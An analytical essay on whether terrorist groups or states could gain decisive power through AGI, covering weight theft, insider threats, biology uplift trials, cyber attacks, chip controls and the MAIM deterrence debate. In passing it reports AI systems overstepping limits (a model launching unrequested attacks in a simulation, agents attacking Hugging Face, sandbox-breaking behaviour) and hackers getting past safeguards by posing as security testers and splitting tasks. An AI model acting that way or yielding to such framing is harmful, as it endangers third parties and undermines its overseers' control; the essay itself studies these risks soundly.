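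Even if a terrorist group stole a model's weights, it would not be ahead of the laboratory that built the model, which would still have its own copy and far more chips to run it on. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading each terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them. A group could buy or rent that many, but the laboratory has tens of thousands. If criminals stole the weights and put them online, terrorists would get them at the same time as everyone else.

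The group would also have to make the model do what the group wanted. Removing the safeguards would be fairly easy, as people already do this with open-weight models. Controlling the model reliably is harder, and the incidents of 2026 show that OpenAI and Anthropic have not managed it with far larger staffs. A group that wants to rule, or to spare its own members, needs an AGI that follows orders. Skipping safety work, which the forum post treats as a way to save time, therefore works only for a group that doesn't much care what its AGI does.

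### Recruiting or planting an insider

The experts RAND consulted in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, though they disagreed about much else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts about a different target, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and found that human sources were the highest-priority threat. An attacker could bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Even a level-one attacker could exploit some weaknesses, such as careless former employees and exposed passwords.

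An insider can smuggle out ideas more easily than model weights. Some of the most important advances in AI are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. But an idea is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Terrorists with a stolen training method would still have to pay for training, although they could sell the method to someone richer.

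An insider trying to copy the weights would have to get past controls designed to prevent it. At level three, RAND recommends that companies let employees work with weights only through software that makes copying difficult, require more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could be secure only if the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Anthropic's security standard does not cover threats from insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticises this exclusion because it probably applies to many employees.

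The most dangerous insider might be someone who could secretly direct the laboratory's own AGI, because that person would have the use of its chips as well as its model, and a thief could not match that computing power. The insider would need to be senior enough to give the system important tasks, keep colleagues from noticing, and be in the right company at the right time. A group cannot know years in advance which laboratory will win, and planting people in all of them would raise the chance that one gets caught. Vetting employees, which the forum post recommends, would make such infiltration harder at little cost.

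### Waiting until AGI is cheap

A patient group could let others do the expensive work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 as algorithms improved. The figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), whose 95% confidence interval runs from about five to 14 months.

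The price of training a model like Grok 4 would have to halve almost nine times to fall from $490 million to $1 million. That would take six years at the central rate, less than four at the fast end of the interval and more than ten at the slow end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that improvements after training add a further threefold gain each year, which would bring the central estimate below three years. Cheaper chips would shorten all of these times. A group can already download open-weight models that trail the frontier by months.

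None of this would put the group in first place, because better algorithms and cheaper chips help the leaders just as much. The leaders would still spend far more. A group with $1 million can buy 1/490 of the computation that went into Grok 4, and more efficient algorithms would not change that ratio. The leaders' budgets have also been growing. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as in 2023, when GPT-4 came out.

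Armed groups have usually gained new technology by adopting what others developed. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give the example of Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. The cartels became much more dangerous without leading the world in drones. By the time a terrorist group could afford to adopt AGI, companies and governments would have had it for years and could use it to defend themselves.

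If a new method cut the cost of AGI a thousandfold, a run costing $490 million would cost $490,000, and a small group that found or stole the method could try to build AGI first. A large laboratory that learned of the method could run it on a thousand times more chips. The group would therefore need to keep the method secret and finish quickly, unless AGI reached a ceiling beyond which more computing power added little. Small groups are also less likely to discover such a method themselves, because they have fewer researchers and can run fewer experiments.

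A theft just before an intelligence explosion would give the thief a model that could improve itself, but the speed of improvement would still depend on computing power. Suppose the thief had a thousandth of the laboratory's computing power. If research speed rose in proportion to computing power, progress that took the laboratory a week would take the thief 19 years. If it rose only with the square root of computing power, the same progress would take 32 weeks. Either way, the laboratory would finish first unless something stopped it. A long safety pause could give the thief enough time to catch up, especially if every other leading laboratory paused too. The thief could also sabotage the laboratory's data centres, but that would not stop the laboratory's competitors, which are only a few months behind.

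### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had more of what this scenario requires than almost any other terrorist group. Under its leader, Shoko Asahara, it tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth go as high as $1 billion. It recruited chemists, physicians and engineers from good universities and built its own laboratories and a chemical plant near Mount Fuji.

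The results were poor for such an investment. Aum released the products of its biological programme several times without killing anyone. It did make sarin, a nerve gas, and killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in June 1994, but its sarin plant never achieved the mass production Asahara wanted. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, the cult hurriedly made a small, impure batch and released it in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Police raided its buildings two days later and soon arrested its leaders.

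Aum had money and trained people, but it struggled to turn knowledge into working technology. Its scientists had little practical experience with weapons, secrecy cut them off from outside experts, and Asahara valued devotion over competence. Making sarin was also much easier than building AGI. German chemists had discovered it in 1938, so Aum was reproducing a weapon more than 50 years old and did not have to beat richer competitors to it. Even by the highest estimate, Aum's entire wealth would have covered only a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

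Other parts of Aum's history are less reassuring. After the Matsumoto attack, the police wrongly suspected a local resident, and the cult stayed free for another nine months. In 2000, five years after the subway attack had made the cult notorious, Japanese police discovered that companies linked to it had written software for government agencies and dozens of large firms. A group like that might well get someone into an AI company or one of its suppliers. Stealing a model would also spare the group some of the technical work at which Aum failed, since a copy of the weights works as well as the original. But the laboratory that built the model would still have the original and would already be training its successor.

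## What a small group could destroy without winning the race

A terrorist group has to overpower everyone else only if it wants to rule the world. Killing people or wrecking things takes less capability, which a model months or years behind the frontier might provide. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, made sarin without leading the world in chemistry.

The danger from such groups therefore depends more on what a cheap, widely available model can help people do than on who wins the race. It also depends on whether everyone else can use AI to stop them.

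### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

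Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and these are so hard to produce that only nine states have the bomb. He imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A ban on the research would probably fail, because other physicists would work out the secret. Governments could not remove all the glass, metal and batteries either. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

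According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

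The argument that a small group could cause a catastrophe has four premises: some technology is destructive enough, many people can use it, at least one of them wants to, and nobody stops that person in time. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" of people who would want to cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million had the skill to do it, and skill were unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both would be 0.0008. If AI gave that skill to one person in a hundred, the expected number would rise to eight, even if nobody's motives changed. These figures are invented, but they show why wide access to such a technology would be dangerous unless something prevented its misuse.

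The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He considers it an open question whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

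The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar and that heavier weapons need large support teams.

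This is a good reason to doubt that the world has already become much more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns technologies that nobody has discovered yet. A black ball would not appear in the data until someone used it. One of Hanson's readers replied that thieves do not have to pay to develop a weapon. Similarly, people who download an open-weight model do not have to pay to train it, because its developer already has.

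In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that invention is not like drawing balls at random. Engineers build on existing technologies step by step, so researchers could map which lines of development lead to danger and avoid them. But a detailed map could also help someone looking for a weapon. Ćirković adds that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of its members, so resisting totalitarianism would shrink the group. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence about real people.

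Bostrom thinks the worst cases would require real-time surveillance of everyone and much stronger global governance. Hanson objects that policies designed for extreme cases often turn out badly, and that strong governance has its own dangers. Whoever ran a worldwide surveillance system would already have much of the power that a state seeking domination would want. This is a strong objection to the remedy, but it does not reduce the original danger.

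### More attempts and better odds

Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds times the severity of a successful attack. AI could increase the expected harm by making attempts more frequent or more likely to succeed, even if successful attacks became no more severe.

Suppose ten groups attempt a catastrophic attack in a decade and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI triples the number of attempts, that chance rises to 26%. If AI also triples each group's chance of success to 3%, it rises to 60%. Together, the two changes raise the expected number of successful attacks ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9.

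AI could have both effects by giving better advice than a manual. A manual cannot answer follow-up questions, adapt its instructions to the available materials or explain what went wrong. A human mentor can, but each conversation gives an informer or the police a chance to discover the plot. AI gives a plotter the same help without involving another person. A company that hosts a model might notice what its users ask, but nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a group's own computers.

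Several attackers used AI for planning in 2025. Kempkey and colleagues list the truck attack in New Orleans, the Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, among others. They found little evidence that AI made these attacks more successful than older methods would have. They also cite a September 2025 review by David Wells, who found no public case in which generative AI had clearly given terrorists a capability that was otherwise hard to obtain. Attack methods in Europe were still conventional in 2024, when Europol counted 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, eight stabbings and six shootings.

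A lack of instructions has rarely been the main obstacle to an attack. Bomb-making manuals were freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because plotters still had to get materials, build a device and avoid detection. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and money also risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately.

The 2025 cases are weak evidence about AGI because the attackers used much less capable models and planned conventional attacks rather than catastrophic ones. Public cases also leave out any plotters whose use of AI nobody discovered.

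Kempkey and colleagues expect the effects to grow as AI improves. In the near term, they see a "realistic possibility" that AI-assisted planning will increase the number of attempts and their success rate, but they think an increase in severity is unlikely. In the longer term, they think increases in attempts and success rate are likely, and an increase in severity is a realistic possibility. They judge the direction of change but not its size, and they assume that terrorist groups will have access to capable models.

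The difference exists mainly because AI agents can carry out tasks as well as give advice. In laboratories, agents have already designed chemical experiments and run them on robotic equipment, but they cannot yet get around screening of chemical purchases or place a device inside a guarded building.

### What the biology trials found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the amount by which AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do the work in a laboratory.

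*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without technical guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

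The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. Cell growing succeeded for 68.8% of its members, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, a slight disadvantage, to 2.62.

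Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells.

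AI made a much bigger difference when the work took place entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. The models often did even better by themselves, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

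An AGI would probably make fewer of the mistakes that held back the participants in the laboratory trial. It might also watch beginners through a camera and correct their technique. But AGI means skill at cognitive work, so a group would still need someone to do the physical work or access to a robotic laboratory. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist group would have to obtain. On the other hand, their participants had only mid-2025 models and four hours of training in using them. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

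GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effects. It also calls for new kinds of trial to measure how much AI helps experts. These new trials would be especially relevant to a group with trained scientists, like Aum.

Even a clear laboratory result would not translate directly into more attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

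### Developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

AI companies also run their own tests and set thresholds at which they consider a model more dangerous. Anthropic's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, concerns help with developing novel weapons. The company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a test in which expert teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said the task would have been impossible in that time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model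 often overestimated how new its ideas were.

The blogger agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. Anthropic sets the threshold, can revise it and judges whether its own models have crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updates the threshold for novel weapons. A model below that threshold might still help someone reproduce a known weapon. The finding that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the threshold is useful evidence about one model but gives no assurance about AGI, which would by definition have the scientific judgement that Mythos 5.2 lacked.

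Some trained people may already be misusing these models. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). That wording does not establish whether the scientists intended to build a weapon. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company also stopped cyber attacks and surveillance. These cases do not show how much misuse Anthropic fails to detect.

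Filters can also fail because nobody has switched them on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but the gap lasted that long even though Anthropic puts a lot of effort into such safeguards.

### Cyber attacks

Hacking is almost entirely cognitive work and requires no laboratory, so today's models are a better guide to what AGI could do in hacking than in biology.

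In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Its operators told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing and broke the attacks into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

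The campaign shows how AI can raise the number of attempted attacks by letting a few people attack many targets at once. It is weaker evidence about what a terrorist group could do, because Anthropic says a state backed these hackers, and stealing information is a different task from shutting down a hospital or a power grid. Anthropic is also the only source for the estimate of how much of the work the AI did.

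GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation suggest that newer models can do more without human help. How often the model attacked depended on its tendency to attack as well as its ability, so it might attack more often if a user asked it to. But a terrorist would have to get past OpenAI's filters, which the test did not include, and real organisations may have staff who notice an intruder.

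An AGI would match skilled hackers, and a group with enough computing power could run many copies. The group might still be unable to devastate civilisation by hacking, because owners can often repair or replace damaged systems, and many of the most important ones differ from one another. The danger would be greater if attackers could disable electricity, water or hospitals in many places for long enough that people died before repairs were finished.

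### Whether defenders' better AI would be enough

Many people hope that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because governments and large companies will have better models and more computing power than any terrorist group. This argument is strongest for software. Once a developer finds and fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safe from attacks that rely on that flaw.

Defenders are already using AI in this way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws in a test based on 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to make Firefox safer, and one of its engineers, Brian Grinstead, said each round left fewer and subtler bugs.

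Grinstead also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. So each new model can still find flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders need to use it before attackers get something similar. Anthropic helps by limiting Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, more strictly than Mythos 5.2. Fable's filters block high-risk security tasks, while organisations can apply for approval to use Mythos.

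Delaying a release can also give defenders time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off wide access to Mythos for four months to build safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). He also worried that distillation could transfer a model's dangerous abilities without its restrictions. If Barry is right that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in security, defenders have about that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model equally good at finding them. That may be enough time for a browser that updates itself, but it is less likely to be enough for a hospital that cannot easily shut down its old equipment.

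Better AI helps less against pathogens than against cyberattacks, because vaccines take longer to deliver than software updates. AI may help scientists design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions while the disease spreads. An attacker could prepare in secret and choose when to begin. Early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air could slow an outbreak even if nobody had anticipated the pathogen, but governments would have to pay for them beforehand.

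Slow institutions can waste a technical advantage. The Japanese police's mistake after the Matsumoto attack gave Aum time to attack Tokyo. Better AI might have helped the police identify the cult sooner, but they would still have had to trust the result and get permission to act on it.

Defenders also have to succeed much more often than attackers. In the earlier example, AI raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.9 a decade. To bring it back to 0.1, defenders would have to stop eight out of every nine attacks that would otherwise succeed. That rate might be acceptable if each attack killed a few hundred people, but even that would be far too high if a single attack could kill a billion.

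One mistake by the defenders may not lead to disaster, because someone planning a biological attack has to get through several stages, such as acquiring materials, producing the pathogen and releasing it, and a failure at any stage can end the plot. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people would not own DNA synthesis machines themselves, and requiring background checks for staff in some laboratories. These controls would still work against someone with an unmonitored open-weight model, as long as that person needed a supplier or laboratory that could refuse to help.

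## A state that wins and imposes its will on other states

Governments have most of what a terrorist group lacks: money, spies, power stations and legal authority over the companies on their territory. The United States and China are the states most likely to win a race to AGI, because the companies closest to the frontier are based there. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Even if a company on its territory built AGI first, a government would gain power over other countries only if it controlled the system and used it against them before they could respond.

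### How a state could come first

A government could build AGI itself. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the US government create a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. At the end of 2026, private companies still lead AGI development. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes this as a problem for the government and urges officials to experiment with AI themselves, partly to find out whether it could lead to a "wonder weapon".

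A single national project would also give spies, saboteurs and ambitious insiders one place to target. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a US-led project write crisis plans as detailed as the nuclear war plan the United States had from 1961 to 2003. These plans would cover imminent Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights by another state, and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

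China may not be trying to win in this sense. Rendall and colleagues write that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An essay from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says no major power wants to fall behind in AI but calls for talks with the United States about cross-border risks. The essay is weak evidence of the government's intentions, because a Chinese university would be unlikely to publish a plan for domination.

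A government could instead direct private laboratories or seize them. Seizing a laboratory would immediately give the government its model weights and chips, though the researchers might resign or work slowly. An American company could challenge an order in court, while a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting the Communist Party. Neither government has publicly taken over a leading laboratory.

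America's clearest advantage is in chips. Washington has tried to protect this lead since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later because Nvidia and others were designing chips to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. The Biden administration extended the restrictions worldwide in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the new rule. Chinese companies could therefore keep renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore.

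American policy has since moved in both directions. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an advanced chip but not its best. From December 2025 to May 2026, his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, though Nvidia and its competitor AMD may have delivered fewer.

On 16 November 2026 the administration restricted rentals of American AI chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies based in China or some 20 other restricted countries more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. The timing was delicate because Trump was preparing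 for talks with Xi Jinping, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted.

The German investor page *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China will have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and will add 1.3 million in 2027, about half of it through rentals abroad. If the new rule blocked all of those rentals, China would end 2027 with the equivalent of 2.35 million H100s instead of 3 million, or about a fifth less. This would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

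Smuggling weakens the controls further. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis claim that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. In March, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, according to the Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, who had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed it was happening.

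China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so a shortage of power is less likely than a shortage of chips to hold back its data centres.

Theft is a much better route for a state than for a terrorist group. The most capable states can mount attacks at RAND's fifth level, well above what the leading companies' security is built to stop. A state also has data centres to run what it steals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the scenario *AI 2027*, in which China steals an American model called Agent-2 in February 2027. The scenario is fiction, but such a theft is plausible because the companies' defences are so weak relative to the attackers' resources.

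If China stole the weights of the best American models, it would draw level with the United States on the day of the theft. American laboratories would still have more chips, so China would probably fall behind again unless it kept stealing or found a way to slow those laboratories down. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, has the same limit. The United States could steal Chinese models too, but it would gain less while those models are behind its own.

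The trailing state's remaining option is sabotage, which could gain it time. A cyberattack might corrupt a training run or disable a data centre's cooling. Each country could do this to the other, and one proposal for keeping the peace depends on this mutual vulnerability.

### What the winner could do

The winner might first try to disable its rivals' armed forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons that nobody else could match. They think the speed of invention would matter more than any single weapon, because a rival that learned to counter one new system might then face another. They believe such a state might even overcome nuclear deterrence, though James Fearon thinks this very unlikely.

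A state could also come to dominate others through economic growth, which would take longer than using military force but would not require destroying their submarines. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AGI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%. After ten years the first is about ten times as large. Its government could then outspend the other on everything, including weapons, while taxing its own people at a lower rate. But it would have to keep AGI from the other economy for the whole decade, even though its own companies would earn more by selling it abroad.

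A winner could use that dependence to coerce other countries without a war. If their hospitals, banks and armies ran on its AI, it could threaten to cut them off. The United States already uses its control over chips in a milder way. Its November rule raises the possibility of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives South-East Asian governments that want to export to America a reason to police their data centres. Cutting off AGI would be a much stronger threat, although countries would have some warning and could keep their own older or open-weight models in reserve.

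A winning state might also be content with less. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) lists military advantage, influence over technical standards and access to new markets among the possible rewards of being first. A country that lost out only on standards and markets would be poorer or less influential, but it could still govern itself.

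### Whether it matters which state wins

Many Americans who want their country to win assume that a Chinese victory would be far worse for the rest of the world than an American one. To judge an autocracy and a democracy by the same standards, one can ask whether anyone inside the winning state could stop it from coercing foreigners, whether those foreigners would have any say, and whether a later government could undo what its predecessor had done.

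A democracy does better on the first and last of these. Voters can remove a leader, courts can block orders, and journalists can expose what the government is doing. Chinese citizens cannot restrain the Communist Party in any of these ways. A policy of domination could therefore outlast its founders more easily in China than in the United States. American restraint during the nuclear monopoly offers some support for this view, though moral and political objections were only part of the reason for it.

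Democratic institutions restrain a government mainly on behalf of the people who can vote it out, and people in other countries have no vote. Britain extended the vote at home during the nineteenth century while ruling India without the consent of Indians. During the Cold War the Soviet Union invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but the democratic United States also helped to overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala.

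Those institutions might also weaken after a victory. A government whose weapons and offices ran on AI would need less cooperation from soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and a head of government could use the same systems to seize power at home. Rendall and colleagues add that the leaders of any state are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. The type of government also wouldn't make much difference if the winner lost control of its AI.

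The winner's regime therefore probably affects how likely it is to show restraint, but doesn't guarantee it, and other countries are unlikely to rely on it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, and that even America's allies would worry that the US might lose control of it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

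If no state can trust a winner, each has a reason to stop the others from winning. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang base a strategy on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a superpower would see a rival's vastly better AI as a threat to its own survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it. They therefore expect that states would disable any project that threatened to give a rival dominance, and that no state would attempt one knowing this.

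*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has finished building the AI, whereas under MAD it destroys a rival that has already attacked it with nuclear weapons. The state would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move up to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. It would mainly try to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

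The strategy works only if states can see what their rivals are doing, sabotage sets a project back, the threat of sabotage is believable, and the resulting conflict stays limited. Critics have disputed all four assumptions. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Much of the published defence therefore comes from one of the strategy's creators.

The assumption that states can see each other's AI projects is easiest to defend for buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. They also think most laboratories' security is too weak to keep out a capable intelligence service. But a satellite picture of a data centre does not show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Rendall and colleagues observe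 that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies the ability to monitor AI progress and interrupt it in time as a key assumption. Its writer, David Abecassis, argued that recursive self-improvement could run its course in days or weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race, with or without MAIM. That is true, but these dangers can still make MAIM fail. Their better answer is inspections and devices that verify where chips are, which could let states agree on an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety. These measures need the rivals' cooperation, so they would be harder to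 arrange as relations worsened.

The premise that sabotage works also has some support. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and protecting a project would take money and time away from research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage would slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, since they hope only to gain some years for states to build a more stable system.

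The prospect of a delay might not deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. To use invented numbers, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, a sabotaged attempt costs it 5, and giving up brings neither gain nor loss. The state should make the attempt if it sees more than about a 5% chance of getting past the saboteurs. To be deterred, it would need to fear something worse than wasted money.

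Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and could still be pushed towards slower and safer methods. If it refused all talks and kept going, others would know its intentions and could respond more harshly. The extra deterrence then depends on whether the threat of escalation is credible.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted that governments would have the foresight to take such aggressive measures. It also questioned whether one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could quickly widen that gap. They also think foresight is hardly needed, because intelligence agencies and military cyber units already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology.

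Another problem is that a threat needs a clear trigger, though Hendrycks and Khoja argue that some ambiguity can help. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying a threshold, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have spared the grid for other reasons. A government would also find it easier to justify retaliating for a blackout than to justify attacking a rival's research.

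Wildeford and Delaney also pointed out that the victim of sabotage might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the project is disrupted either way. Yet they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line, and a warning is not much use if the rival doesn't know who sent it. A state might even blame the wrong culprit. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a "robot insurgency", players acting as senior American officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker was a key need. On a smaller scale, OpenAI was slow to trace the real attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

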